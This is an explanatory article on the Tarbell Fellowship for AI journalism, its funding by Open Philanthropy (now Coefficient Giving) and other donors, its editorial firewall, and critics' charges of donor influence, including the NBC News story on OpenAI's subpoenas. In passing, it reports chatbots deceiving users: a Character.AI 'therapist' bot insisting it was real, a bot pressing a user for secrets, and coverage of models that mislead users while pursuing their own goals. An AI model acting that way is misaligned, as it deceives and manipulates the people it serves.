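# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Tarbell Fellowship for AI journalism and its critics

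## The fellowship and the grants behind it

The Tarbell Fellowship is a one-year program that trains journalists to cover artificial intelligence and then pays their salaries while they report for established news organizations. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, an American nonprofit, runs it. Most of the center's known funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Coefficient Giving also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction. Critics in the technology industry and the conservative press argue that a funder with strong views on those risks should not be paying the reporters who cover them. Tarbell and Coefficient Giving answer that donors have no say over any story.

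A fellow spends three months on a remote course and nine months in a newsroom in the United States, Britain or Hong Kong, with a possible extra year. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's *Fellowship*, the page for applicants to the 2027–28 class, advertises salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the local cost of living. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years in the profession, get $115,000 to $135,000. An older fundraising page, *Tarbell*, which lists the 2024 placements, put the maximum stipend at $50,000.

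### From Training for Good to the Tarbell Center

Cillian Crosson, who is still the executive director, started the fellowship in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for nonprofits. Training for Good, which Crosson had co-founded, ran the program at first. By September 2025, when the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism appealed for donations, the fellowship was one of its four programs. The center also made reporting grants of $1,000 to $15,000, supported senior writers as journalists in residence, and published Transformer, a news and analysis outlet for people who make decisions about AI in government and industry.

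The fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, a critical Washington Examiner article from late 2025. Tarbell's story target grew faster, from 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029 on the older fundraising page to 10,000 stories by 2030 in the 2025 appeal. On the older page, Tarbell also hoped to become about the size of the Pulitzer Center, which funds reporting around the world.

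That appeal also included a plan to start giving money directly to newsrooms, with a $500,000 pilot in 2026. In October 2026, Semafor's media editor reported a much larger version of the plan in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026). Tarbell was pledging $10 million by the end of 2027 to fund coverage of AI at mainstream and independent outlets, through a new fund for institutional grants. These grants go to news organizations or shows, while the fellowship pays individual reporters.

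### The funder and its grants

Open Philanthropy began as a way to manage the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the movement's members treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. Moskovitz has publicly identified with the movement, and in 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Open Philanthropy has also funded work outside AI, including an assessment of air-quality projects and housing advocacy in Washington.

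Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving during a period of bad press. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that a run of critical stories in Politico had bothered the organization, which hired more experienced political communications staff in the same months as it changed its name. Tani did not say that the stories caused the name change.

Open Philanthropy announced its first grant for the fellowship in September 2023, giving Training for Good $575,000 to provide additional support for the fellowship, help with the organization's general running costs, and extend one current fellow's stay. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces a revised text of the grant, which states the same purposes but puts the amount at $999,000, with a note that Open Philanthropy updated it in February 2025. The note gives no reason, so the extra $424,000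 could be a top-up or a correction.

The last line of the text placed the grant in Open Philanthropy's program for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction." That helps explain why the funder paid for journalism. Whoever approved the money must have thought that a fellowship for reporters would help that community. Perhaps they expected some fellows to join it, or perhaps they only wanted its concerns to reach reporters who could follow the technical arguments. Either way, the funder had a purpose beyond the general health of the news business.

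It is harder to say how far that purpose extended. In the same text, Open Philanthropy described the fellows as early-career journalists interested in covering emerging technologies, especially AI, and set no condition on their views or stories. Part of the money also went to Training for Good's general costs, so the funder may have chosen the program as much for its opinion of that organization as for its hopes for the reporters. A grantmaker can also believe that better-informed reporting will serve its cause without trying to steer the reporting. The filing is good evidence of the funder's motive in 2023, but it is no evidence of what any article said, and it cannot settle why the funder made the later grants.

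In its 2025 appeal to donors, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism said newsrooms were likely to cover AI badly, partly because journalists doubted that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or threaten society as a whole. It attributed this skepticism largely to a lack of engagement with the evidence. It wanted AI to be treated at least as urgently as climate change, and every major newsroom to have reporters with a deep understanding of the large-scale risks. This suggests that Tarbell expects well-informed reporters to take those risks seriously, or at least to stop dismissing them. Tarbell also argued that investigations are expensive, that newsrooms have shrunk, and that companies can break voluntary promises or lobby out of sight when nobody has time to look. These more conventional arguments would hold even for a donor who thought the talk of catastrophe was overblown.

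Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy made two more grants to support Tarbell, $816,000 in November 2024 and $2,888,000 in August 2025. The August 2025 grant was larger than the two earlier ones combined. The three grants total $4,703,000, using the revised figure for 2023.

Even so, these three grants seem to be a small part of the whole. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants called Trace, lists five grants from Coefficient Giving totaling $23,100,930. If the three grants above are among the five, the other two must account for about $18.4 million. Trace's total is compiled from public sources, so it is a little less reliable than a figure from the funder itself, but it is consistent with what Tarbell has promised to newsrooms. Without the $18.4 million, all the funding Trace records for Tarbell since 2022 comes to about $7.6 million,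 which is less than that promise alone. Tarbell could hardly have made it without a large new commitment from someone.

### The other donors

Trace puts Tarbell's total receipts at $25,993,457, in 17 grants from 11 funders.

| Donor | Number of grants | Share of total | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | five | 89% | $23,100,930 |
| Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | three | 8% | $2,110,000 |
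| EA Infrastructure Fund | one | 2% | $593,334 |
| Future of Life Institute | one | 1% | $150,000 |
| Seven small donors | seven | under 1% | $39,193 |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long funded work on AI risk, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends where some of his funding should go. The latest of the three gifts, $807,000 for general support, came in September 2026. The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for projects that build the effective altruism movement. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its donation became an issue when a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported on OpenAI's legal threats against groups that included the institute.

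So the donors listed after Coefficient Giving in the table share its broad outlook. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, has also received money from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner. A critic who objects to Coefficient Giving's views on AI would find little among the other donors to balance them.

Coefficient Giving's true share of Tarbell's income is somewhat lower than 89%, because Trace covers AI safety grants and misses some of Tarbell's other supporters. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names several of them, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, the Casey & Family Foundation, the Newman Family Charitable Fund and ACX Grants, but gives no amounts. The share is unlikely to be much lower. To bring it down to 80%, the missing donors would need to have given nearly $2.9 million between them, about as much as all the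 other donors in the table combined.

Tarbell has tried to attract smaller gifts, but this has had little effect on the balance of its funding. In its 2025 appeal it offered to match donations one for one, up to $200,000, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It ran part of that campaign on Manifund, which keeps the Trace database and also passes donations on to charitable projects. The page raised $28,650. On September 24, 2026, Tarbell returned all of it and stopped accepting money through the platform, in protest at Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, a former executive in the FTX cryptocurrency group who had pleaded guilty to fraud. Trace still counts the returned donations, but they are too small to change any of the percentages.

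### The firewall

Because so much of Tarbell's money comes from one source, its defense depends on a rule it calls a firewall, under which neither donors nor Tarbell itself may influence what its journalists report. Tarbell states on its website, according to the Washington Examiner, that neither it nor its donors have editorial control over what fellows produce. Crosson told Tani in 2025 that fellows and their host newsrooms have total autonomy and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles." Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications and a former executive editor of Time, told Tani that the funder is not involved in coverage decisions.

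The reporting grants, which pay for individual stories, have their own rules. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in the newsletter The Dossier, summarizes them and calls the whole enterprise an influence operation. According to the article, a panel of judges scores the applications, Tarbell's staff do not see or shape a story before publication, and every funded story discloses the grant. The Dossier had no motive to make these safeguards sound better than they are, which is some reason to trust its summary. The article also reports that Tarbell's staff decide who gets the money when the judges disagree, which is the detail that best supports its case.

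Transformer has the most detailed written policy. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* states that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that funders do not help choose stories, review the reporting, or influence its conclusions or framing. The editors also claim independence from Tarbell, their publisher. They promise to disclose the funding relationship whenever they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one.

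Transformer can be independent in this way and still have a point of view, which it states openly. Its editors believe there is a real chance that AI will soon reshape society, and that it could pose risks to society as a whole. They cover AI on that basis and invite disagreement. This outlook is Transformer's alone, and fellows at Bloomberg or the Guardian work to those newsrooms' standards.

Disclosure is the public's main check on these arrangements. Tarbell publishes a list of its donors, identifies the largest, and has given broad ranges for the size of some donations. The Washington Examiner found the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each listed at between $100,000 and $1 million. Readers who know to look can find out who funds Tarbell, but they depend on the host newsroom to mention it in a fellow's story, and newsrooms do not always do so in time. NBC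 News added a note about the Future of Life Institute's donation only after OpenAI had complained.

Enforcement also falls mostly to the newsrooms. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, told Tani that fellows answer to editors at those publications and not to Tarbell, although none would discuss it on the record. This is probably the strongest part of the system, because a donor who wanted to slant a fellow's story would need help from an editor who works for neither the donor nor Tarbell and has a reputation to protect. Transformer lacks that protection because Tarbell publishes it and its own editors apply its policy.

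However, editors can protect only the stories that reach them, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism helps choose the reporters. The center says that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." Under its timetable for the 2027–28 class, candidates take a work test over the winter, interview with Tarbell in January or February, and start interviewing with newsrooms in February.

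## What fellows do and what the program has achieved

By its own count, the Tarbell Fellowship chose seven people from more than 950 applicants for its first class in 2023. Applications have since passed 2,000, according to *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (sawyer, 2025), a job advertisement that Sawyer Bernath, the center's operations director, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, and the center regularly recruits there.

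### A year in the program

In its recruitment post for the 2024 class, the center said it wanted people with a deep interest in AI, a passion for journalism, excellent writing, persistence, and an open mind. The center described open-mindedness as wanting to know the truth of a story even when it conflicts with one's own beliefs. Applicants sent a CV, short essays and up to three writing samples. Newsroom experience helped but was not essential.

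None of these criteria requires an applicant to think AI is dangerous. But assessors must also judge how well applicants understand AI. An assessor who shares the center's view that skeptical journalists have mostly not engaged with the evidence could unintentionally mark down a well-informed skeptic. The criteria alone don't show whether this happens.

The program has narrowed its focus to AI since it began. Training for Good first looked for journalists with up to five years of experience who were interested in topics such as global poverty and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The center now wants journalists and subject-matter experts who will cover AI, and it reserves some places for senior reporters.

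The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism plans to pick its 2027–28 fellows in late March 2027. The remote course runs full-time from June 7 to August 6, with guest lectures and graded assignments on AI and journalism. Fellows then meet in person for a week of talks, workshops and networking, with their travel paid. From September to May, they work as reporters in one of seven cities, including London, Hong Kong and Seattle. The 2024 course took about ten hours a week for eight weeks and covered AI policy and technology, so fellows now get far more training, including in how to report.

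Tarbell pays the fellows during the placement, but their stories go through the same fact-checking as everything else the host newsroom publishes, according to the Washington Examiner, which is otherwise critical of the program.

Pay has risen quickly. The advertisement for the 2025 class of the Tarbell Fellowship offered $50,000, although that September the center told donors the maximum was $70,000. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) lists the next year's rates.

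| Class | Fellows | Standard pay | Senior pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | $35,000–$50,000 | — |
| 2025–26 | 16 | $50,000 as advertised | — |
| 2026–27 | 20 planned, five of them senior | $60,000–$80,000 | $90,000–$110,000 |
| 2027–28 | To be chosen in March 2027 | $75,000–$120,000 | $115,000–$135,000 |

The lowest salary for 2027–28 is one and a half times the highest stipend for 2024. Higher pay allows people who could not afford to live in New York or London on $50,000 to take part, and it helps the center attract experienced reporters. Donors also pay much more for each placement as a result.

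### Reporting grants and residencies

Journalists who do not want a year-long post can apply for a grant to report a single story. The maximum grant rose to $20,000 in 2026, and freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world are eligible. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six subjects for the summer round: the leading AI companies, AI policy and politics, explanatory journalism, AI in governments and militaries, effects on work, and developments in China. Most of these subjects would interest an editor with no view on catastrophic risk.

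The judges score proposals on their potential impact, likely audience and feasibility, and on the applicant's experience. Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants* describes the panel as independent and names five members, including an editor at The Wall Street Journal and a former managing editor at Axios. At least one member, Shakeel Hashim, works for the center that awards the grants, as editor of its publication Transformer.

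Residencies give established writers several months to work on AI. By September 2025 the center had supported three residents. Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, stayed on to build Transformer. Nathaniel Popper, formerly of The New York Times, spent six months researching AI and then became an editor at Bloomberg. Yi-Ling Liu, a former China editor at Rest of World, covered Chinese AI. The center wanted to support eight residents a year by 2027.

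### What the center says it is for

The Tarbell Center says in its mission statement that it supports journalism that helps society navigate advanced AI. On Idealist, a job site for nonprofits, it adds that it wants "fact-based reporting and diverse perspectives" and hopes to keep AI development open to public debate. The center similarly told business journalists, in *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026), that it wanted to give newsrooms the capacity to cover the most consequential technology of the time.

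The center has been more specific on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its post for the 2024 class, it argued that people who want to reduce the risks from advanced AI neglect journalism as a career. It warned that researchers could lose control of AI systems or that malicious people could turn them into weapons. The fellowship would create a community of journalists who could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI," draw attention to particular policy proposals and safety standards, and hold the big AI labs to account. The 2026 recruitment post again mentioned policy proposals and accountability.

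Holding powerful companies to account is ordinary journalism, but driving engagement with particular policy proposals is closer to advocacy. It could, however, just mean getting readers to notice a bill. The forum posts were also written to recruit people who already worried about AI and needed a reason to choose journalism over research or policy work. Still, the center chose to make this argument, which shows that reducing risk was part of the program's purpose as well as its main funder's.

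Bernath's post is the fullest account of how someone inside the center reconciles that purpose with editorial independence. Crosson asked for the post but did not review it, and Bernath says the views are personal. Bernath takes seriously the possibility that AI could cause human extinction and assumes that readers do too. Bernath argues that Tarbell concentrates on established news outlets because they check their reporting, which gives people shared facts to argue about even when they distrust a paper's opinions.

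Bernath also says that Tarbell is "not an advocacy org" and often funds reporting that its staff disagree with or consider less important. One reason is that the staff are probably wrong about some things and would never find out if they supported only people who agreed with them. Another is that if Tarbell placed believers in existential risk at every outlet and had them write about superintelligence, people would accuse it of manipulating journalism. Bernath says they would be right, and that the scandal would also damage the wider effort to reduce the risk.

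The last reason is that editors want far more stories about everyday AI than about extinction, and Bernath says it is hard to tell which stories are relevant to existential risk. Tarbell therefore has to fund a lot of reporting on related subjects. Bernath warns applicants that anyone who gets frustrated by "enforced neutrality on contentious topics" should not work there.

A critic could fairly say that two of these reasons are tactical. They explain why open advocacy would backfire or find no buyers, but we can't infer from them what the staff would fund if editors wanted more stories about extinction. Bernath also concedes, however, that steering coverage would be wrong, in a post for readers who might have welcomed such steering. That makes the post better evidence of a sincere rule against advocacy than a statement to the press would be, though it isn't evidence of how well the staff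 follow the rule when they choose among applicants.

### Placements and careers

By September 2025, the Tarbell Center said it had supported more than 50 journalists across all its programs, including 25 fellowship placements. It had placed Aisha Down at the Guardian, Harry Booth at Time, Rocket Drew at The Information, Vincent Chow at the South China Morning Post and Nilesh Christopher at the Los Angeles Times. Later hosts include CBS News. These outlets are large or respected, and a young reporter would normally struggle to get into any of them.

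The center also said that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. That is about six people at most, because the classes of 2023 and 2024 had only 14 members between them and the 2025 class had just begun its placements. Others were freelancing, had left journalism, or had stayed at their host newsroom for a second year that Tarbell paid for. Some hosts evidently wanted to keep their fellows, but it is unclear whether they would have paid to do so.

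Charity Entrepreneurship, which incubated Training for Good, published a forecast that Training for Good would move two to four journalists into full-time jobs at major outlets in 2023. According to an early fundraising page for the Tarbell Fellowship, Time hired one fellow from the first class and Semafor hired another, which would meet the low end of the forecast. The fellow at Time expected to cover global development, and the one at Semafor expected to cover nuclear policy and national security. A third fellow had philanthropic funding to write about risks from AI, and a fourth was writing about intimate partner violence for the New Yorker. Only one of the four planned to specialize in AI, which fits the program's broader scope at the time.

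### The stories

The center listed more than 25 projects that its reporting grants had supported. They included a project published by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico on the American weapons company Anduril's ambitions in Britain, an MIT Technology Review project on AI's demand for energy, and a Le Monde article on how to test the safety of AI models. Of the three, the Le Monde article is closest to the concerns of Tarbell's main funder.

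The work of Effie Webb, who was probably a Tarbell fellow, had a more visible effect. She joined the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, as a "tech fellow" around September 2025, according to the Bureau's *Children and chatbots* (2025). The Bureau's description does not name Tarbell, so the connection is an inference, based on Tarbell placements beginning in September and the center listing the Bureau among its past hosts.

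Webb investigated Character.AI, a service where users create and talk to chatbots. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children* describes a bot based on the dead sex offender that pressed Webb to share secrets, and a "therapist" bot that insisted it was real. The BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* noted that the Epstein bot had logged more than 3,000 chats. Webb also found companions modeled on school shooters and gang leaders.

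On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. The ban is hard to credit to the investigation, because the company was already under heavy pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to lawmakers and a series of lawsuits over harm to children. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) itself later wrote that the age limits followed the lawsuits. The BBC listed the Epstein bot among several earlier criticisms, including the 2024 discovery of bots impersonating two dead British teenagers.

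The reporting more plausibly had some influence in Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a British peer and longtime digital rights campaigner, credited it with drawing attention to the dangers, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. In 2026 Kidron won a vote on an amendment, and the government said it would bring in further regulations.

Webb is now a reporter at the Bureau and has won a 2026–27 fellowship from the Pulitzer Center. The center announced that class of fellows in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026), which accused technology companies of promoting "inevitability and extinction narratives" and called for reporting on AI's present effects. If Webb was a Tarbell fellow, at least one of the program's alumni has since won money from a funder with a very different outlook.

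### How donors have judged it

The most detailed outside praise comes from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had interviewed. As one of the people Manifund trusts to recommend donations, he recommended $10,000 for Tarbell in September 2025. In a comment reproduced by Manifund, he said that fellows often asked better questions and wrote more accurate articles than their senior colleagues. He said they had read the research beforehand and pressed on its weaknesses, and added that by "better" he did not mean that they agreed with him.

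This testimony is useful because a researcher is well placed to spot mistakes in an article about the research. But it is one person's impression, based on an unstated number of interviews. Hobbhahn could say little about how fellows treat people who think the risks are exaggerated, or about stories on labor or energy.

Marcus Abramovitch, who gave $7,500, thought Tarbell had done more and better work on AI coverage than anyone else, but worried that it wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective. Abramovitch admitted to having done few calculations. The praise is not fully independent, because Abramovitch cited Hobbhahn's recommendation as a great sign. The concern about growth has become more relevant since then, because salaries are higher and the budget for institutional grants is much larger.

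Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an annual guide for donors to nonprofits, wrote in November 2025 that Tarbell had sponsored at least one person who went on to do good work. But Mowshowitz doubted whether people entering the field needed fellowships, since there was already plenty of technology reporting. Even so, Mowshowitz rated Tarbell's need for funding as high and would have been happy to see it get much more.

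All three were donors or advisers to donors, and they shared at least some of the program's concern about AI. They had reason to care whether the money was well spent, but none of them systematically compared fellows' articles with other reporters' work. Open Philanthropy, the main funder, reported no results in the public text of its 2023 grant. It has given far more since, which suggests that it was satisfied, but the renewed funding does not show outsiders what the funder measured.

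Counting placements cannot settle the question either, because it leaves out what would have happened without the program. Training for Good started from the belief that talented people neglect useful careers partly because there is no clear way in. That may be true of a machine learning researcher with no newspaper experience, but it is less likely to be true of a strong young reporter who beat hundreds of applicants and might soon have found a job anyway. Without a fellow, a newsroom might also have assigned a staff reporter to the same story or used its own money to hire someone else.

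In some cases the program probably added a reporter the newsroom would not otherwise have had. NBC News took on its fellow in September 2025, a month before it announced major layoffs, and probably would not have paid for the post itself. To find out how common this is, the center could compare the careers of fellows with those of the finalists it turned down. It could also check whether host newsrooms publish more original reporting on AI than similar newsrooms without a fellow, and whether they keep doing so after the funding ends.

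## The NBC News story on OpenAI and the charge of donor influence

In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had used legal tactics against nonprofit groups that criticized it. OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven of them, according to Futurism's summary of the story. The subpoenas were part of its court fight with Elon Musk, a co-founder who accuses the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The groups in the story included the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors.

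Other newsrooms had already covered much of this. The San Francisco Standard reported in September that a sheriff's deputy had served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small nonprofit called Encode, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune on October 10, covered Calvin's public accusation that OpenAI was using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. He said the company had demanded all his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had in practice asked for a list of every journalist the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

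Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said Encode had raised legitimate questions by supporting Musk in court without fully disclosing its funding. Encode says Musk does not fund it.

The story was already public when NBC's fellow added to it, so it is hard to argue that Tarbell's money made the subpoenas news. The Standard and Fortune are on the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's current list of partner newsrooms, but there is no sign that Tarbell paid for either article.

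According to Tani, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about who had paid the reporter but did not object to the reporting. NBC then added a disclosure to the article without announcing the change. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint.

OpenAI had also been asking its nonprofit critics who funded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, accusing them of dodging the issue of "who is really funding them." The Standard found that OpenAI had offered little evidence for its suspicion that Musk and other rivals were behind these groups. OpenAI's complaint to NBC was better supported, because the institute had given money to Tarbell and NBC had not told its readers.

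### A small donor and a late disclosure

The institute's $150,000 was about 3% of what it and Open Philanthropy had together given Tarbell by then, and gifts from other donors would lower its share of Tarbell's total funding further.

The institute had earmarked its $150,000 for Tarbell's reporting grants, according to its February 2025 notice of the grant, *Tarbell*. Reporting grants pay established journalists to investigate current and future harms from AI, so the money did not directly pay the NBC fellow's salary, although a gift to one program can free up money for another. Tarbell planned to award $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, according to its appeal on Manifund, so the institute's gift would have covered about 43% of that total if Tarbell spent the whole gift that year.

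NBC should still have told readers about the connection from the start, because the story dealt with accusations that a powerful company was trying to silence the institute. A donor that supplies 3% of a nonprofit's money is unlikely to control a reporter at a television network, but readers can judge that for themselves only if they know about the donation. When a newsroom discloses the connection after the company under scrutiny complains, readers may also wonder what else it left out.

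Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, had already disclosed the same conflict. Hashim's September 2025 article *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do* included a note that the publisher received funding from the institute. Tarbell also published its list of donors. NBC's editors may have missed the connection or thought it too minor to mention. Neither they nor Tarbell has publicly explained the omission.

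According to the Washington Examiner, NBC told readers in a note that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell. That dealt with the immediate conflict, since the institute was in the story. But Open Philanthropy had given about 31 times as much, which a reader worried about the outlook of Tarbell's backers would also have wanted to know. Tofel (2026) argues in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that newsrooms building tools with an AI company's money should name the company as well as any intermediary. By the same reasoning, a note that names only the Tarbell Center is of little use to readers who have never heard of the center.

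Naming only the smaller donor can also mislead readers. After reading Semafor's account, the Canadian commentator Stephen Downes wrote that the Future of Life Institute funds Tarbell, but mentioned no other donor.

### The Washington Examiner's review

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner looked at whether the fellows' work as a whole reflects the donors' concerns. It reviewed articles by the 2025 class and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It also said many of the fellows' angles were popular with AI safety advocates in the effective altruism movement.

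Fellows had written about chatbots that might enable self-harm or eating disorders, risks to sensitive data, deepfakes, misinformation, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centers' energy use. They had also covered models that mislead users while pursuing their own goals.

Of these, only the last is a distinctive concern of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Bigotry, deepfakes and energy use are standard subjects for critics who consider talk of extinction a distraction, and many reporters with no connection to Tarbell write about chatbots that harm teenagers. This would be an odd selection if the donors were paying for coverage of their own fears.

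The Examiner did not say how many articles it had read or how many fell under each topic. It also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, so readers can't tell whether the fellows wrote about safety and regulation more often than those reporters did. Tarbell hires people to cover AI, and both subjects were bound to come up in a year when California was passing a safety law. A fairer test would compare fellows' articles with their colleagues' work at the same outlets in the same months, with the bylines hidden from the scorers.

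The Examiner did find a handful of stories about positive uses of AI but gave them little weight because the same authors often wrote negative ones. Its example was the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported on a Chinese company's gains in research efficiency and, a few days later, on a study suggesting that flattering chatbots might damage mental health. Most editors would consider that mix normal for a reporter covering AI.

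The article also argued that negative headlines attract more readers and often suit effective altruists. But if such headlines do attract more readers, newsrooms have a commercial reason to run them whether or not Tarbell pays anyone.

### Semafor's report

Tani made OpenAI's complaint public on December 7, 2025, and described it as part of a wider fight over how the press covers AI. The fight set technologists and investors who want faster development with few restrictions, often called accelerationists, against people who want stronger safeguards. Tani noted that the Examiner's article had appeared around the time Semafor began asking about Tarbell. Someone may have been pitching the subject to several outlets, though Tani did not say so, and that would not make the facts less true.

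Tani disclosed that Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani did not say why. The episode shows that a host can end a placement early, an option that would help an editor who felt a fellow was pushing an agenda.

Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani it was revealing that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. An unnamed executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward." Tani's account of the complaint mentions no factual error, which supports Crosson's point about the findings. But an accurate story can still need a disclosure, and NBC evidently thought this one did.

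Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, said the funder believes AI could speed up science and economic growth but could also pose unprecedented risks, and called this a common-sense view. Bajekal said Coefficient Giving had every reason to think that Tarbell and the newsrooms were upholding editorial standards. The newsrooms refused to discuss the arrangements on the record, which was awkward for organizations that ask others to be open.

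Tani credited the fellows with scoops, including some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that some of their work had been positive about AI. But with trust in the press at a record low, Tani thought editors should hesitate before taking in reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view on one of the world's biggest stories.

### How money could shape coverage

The critics run together several kinds of influence, and the firewall protects against some of them much better than others.

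The crudest form of donor influence would be an instruction to write or slant a story. None of the critical articles quotes a fellow or editor who describes one, and The Dossier, as hostile as any of them, concedes that no memo with orders to reporters has surfaced. An instruction could stay secret, but the resulting story would have to be approved by the host outlet's editors, and dozens of current and former fellows could expose the practice. There was also little need for an instruction in the NBC case, since any reporter covering OpenAI that October would have wanted the subpoena story.

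Tarbell can also influence coverage by choosing the fellows. Downes thought it had "already exercised its influence through the selection of fellowship winners," whatever happened in the newsroom afterward. The Dossier makes the same argument at greater length, saying that a funder that picks the reporters doesn't need to edit their copy.

Tarbell's recruitment gives this argument some support. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Tarbell advertised the class that would start placements in September 2025, the month the NBC fellow arrived. It said ideal applicants "are concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence." That is hard to reconcile with its assurance that it does not judge applicants on ideological alignment.

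The advertisement is weaker evidence than it first looks. Tarbell wrote it for a forum where concern about AI's risks is common, and someone can have that concern without thinking that AI will kill everyone. The advertisement also presented the concern as ideal rather than required, and host newsrooms interview the candidates themselves. Still, Tarbell told potential applicants that it preferred people who shared a concern with its main funder, and the firewall does not address that preference.

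Tarbell has more say over topics in its reporting grants than in the fellowship. On its fundraising page, *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, Tarbell offers to pay for work on current and future harms from the most advanced models, and for investigations of AI companies and lobbying. A story about AI improving cancer screening might be a poor fit for these grants. The host's editors assign fellows their stories, so Tarbell's preference affects fellows only indirectly, through their training and the interests that got them chosen.

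The Examiner gave a related example from outside Tarbell. In June 2025, Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a center-left outlet, for journalism on abundance, progress and economic growth. The Argument later published an article calling for people to be able to sue AI companies and a favorable review of a book that says those companies are risking human extinction. Open Philanthropy need not have asked for these articles. It may have picked an outlet whose writers already held such views, or the writers may have reached them on their own.

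Free labor could change coverage even if Tarbell chose its fellows at random, because a newsroom that gets an AI reporter at no cost will probably publish more about AI, including its dangers, than it would have otherwise. NBC News, which took on its fellow shortly before its layoffs, is the obvious example. At nine months each, the 16 fellows in the 2025 class would supply 12 years of full-time reporting. That is tiny compared with the total volume of AI news, but an extra reporter can make a big difference to a small desk.

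Tarbell would be unlikely to dispute this, since the program's purpose is to add reporters. It told donors on Manifund that ordinary technology desks tend to favor product releases and funding deals over longer-term trends, and that it wanted to correct that. The critics disagree with Tarbell about whether the additional coverage is worth having. A firewall is irrelevant to that question because it limits a funder's influence on individual stories but doesn't affect how many reporters cover AI.

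The last possibility is that reporters avoid offending the people who pay them. This is the hardest to detect because the only evidence would be the absence of certain stories. A fellow hoping for a second year on Tarbell's payroll could decide, without any prompting, not to investigate Coefficient Giving. Tani ran into a mild version of the problem while reporting on Tarbell, when a leading thinker on media ethics in nonprofits declined to comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

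Some evidence points against a general reluctance. Fellows have written critically about Anthropic, a company with ties to Coefficient Giving. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim promoted a Transformer article in which Veronica Irwin called on political action committees backing AI safety to be more open about their donors. These committees, which raise money to influence elections, share many of the funder's concerns.

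In its appeal to donors, Tarbell gave two examples of lobbying that deserved scrutiny: the fight over an earlier California safety bill and a new political committee that favored the AI industry. Both concerned industry influence, and neither involved an investigation of Coefficient Giving. The appeal did not mention lobbying by safety groups, and the critical reporting on Open Philanthropy that Tani described had come from Politico. The NBC story could not show whether a fellow would report critically on a donor, because the donor in that story was one of the groups complaining about OpenAI.

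### Other funders with views

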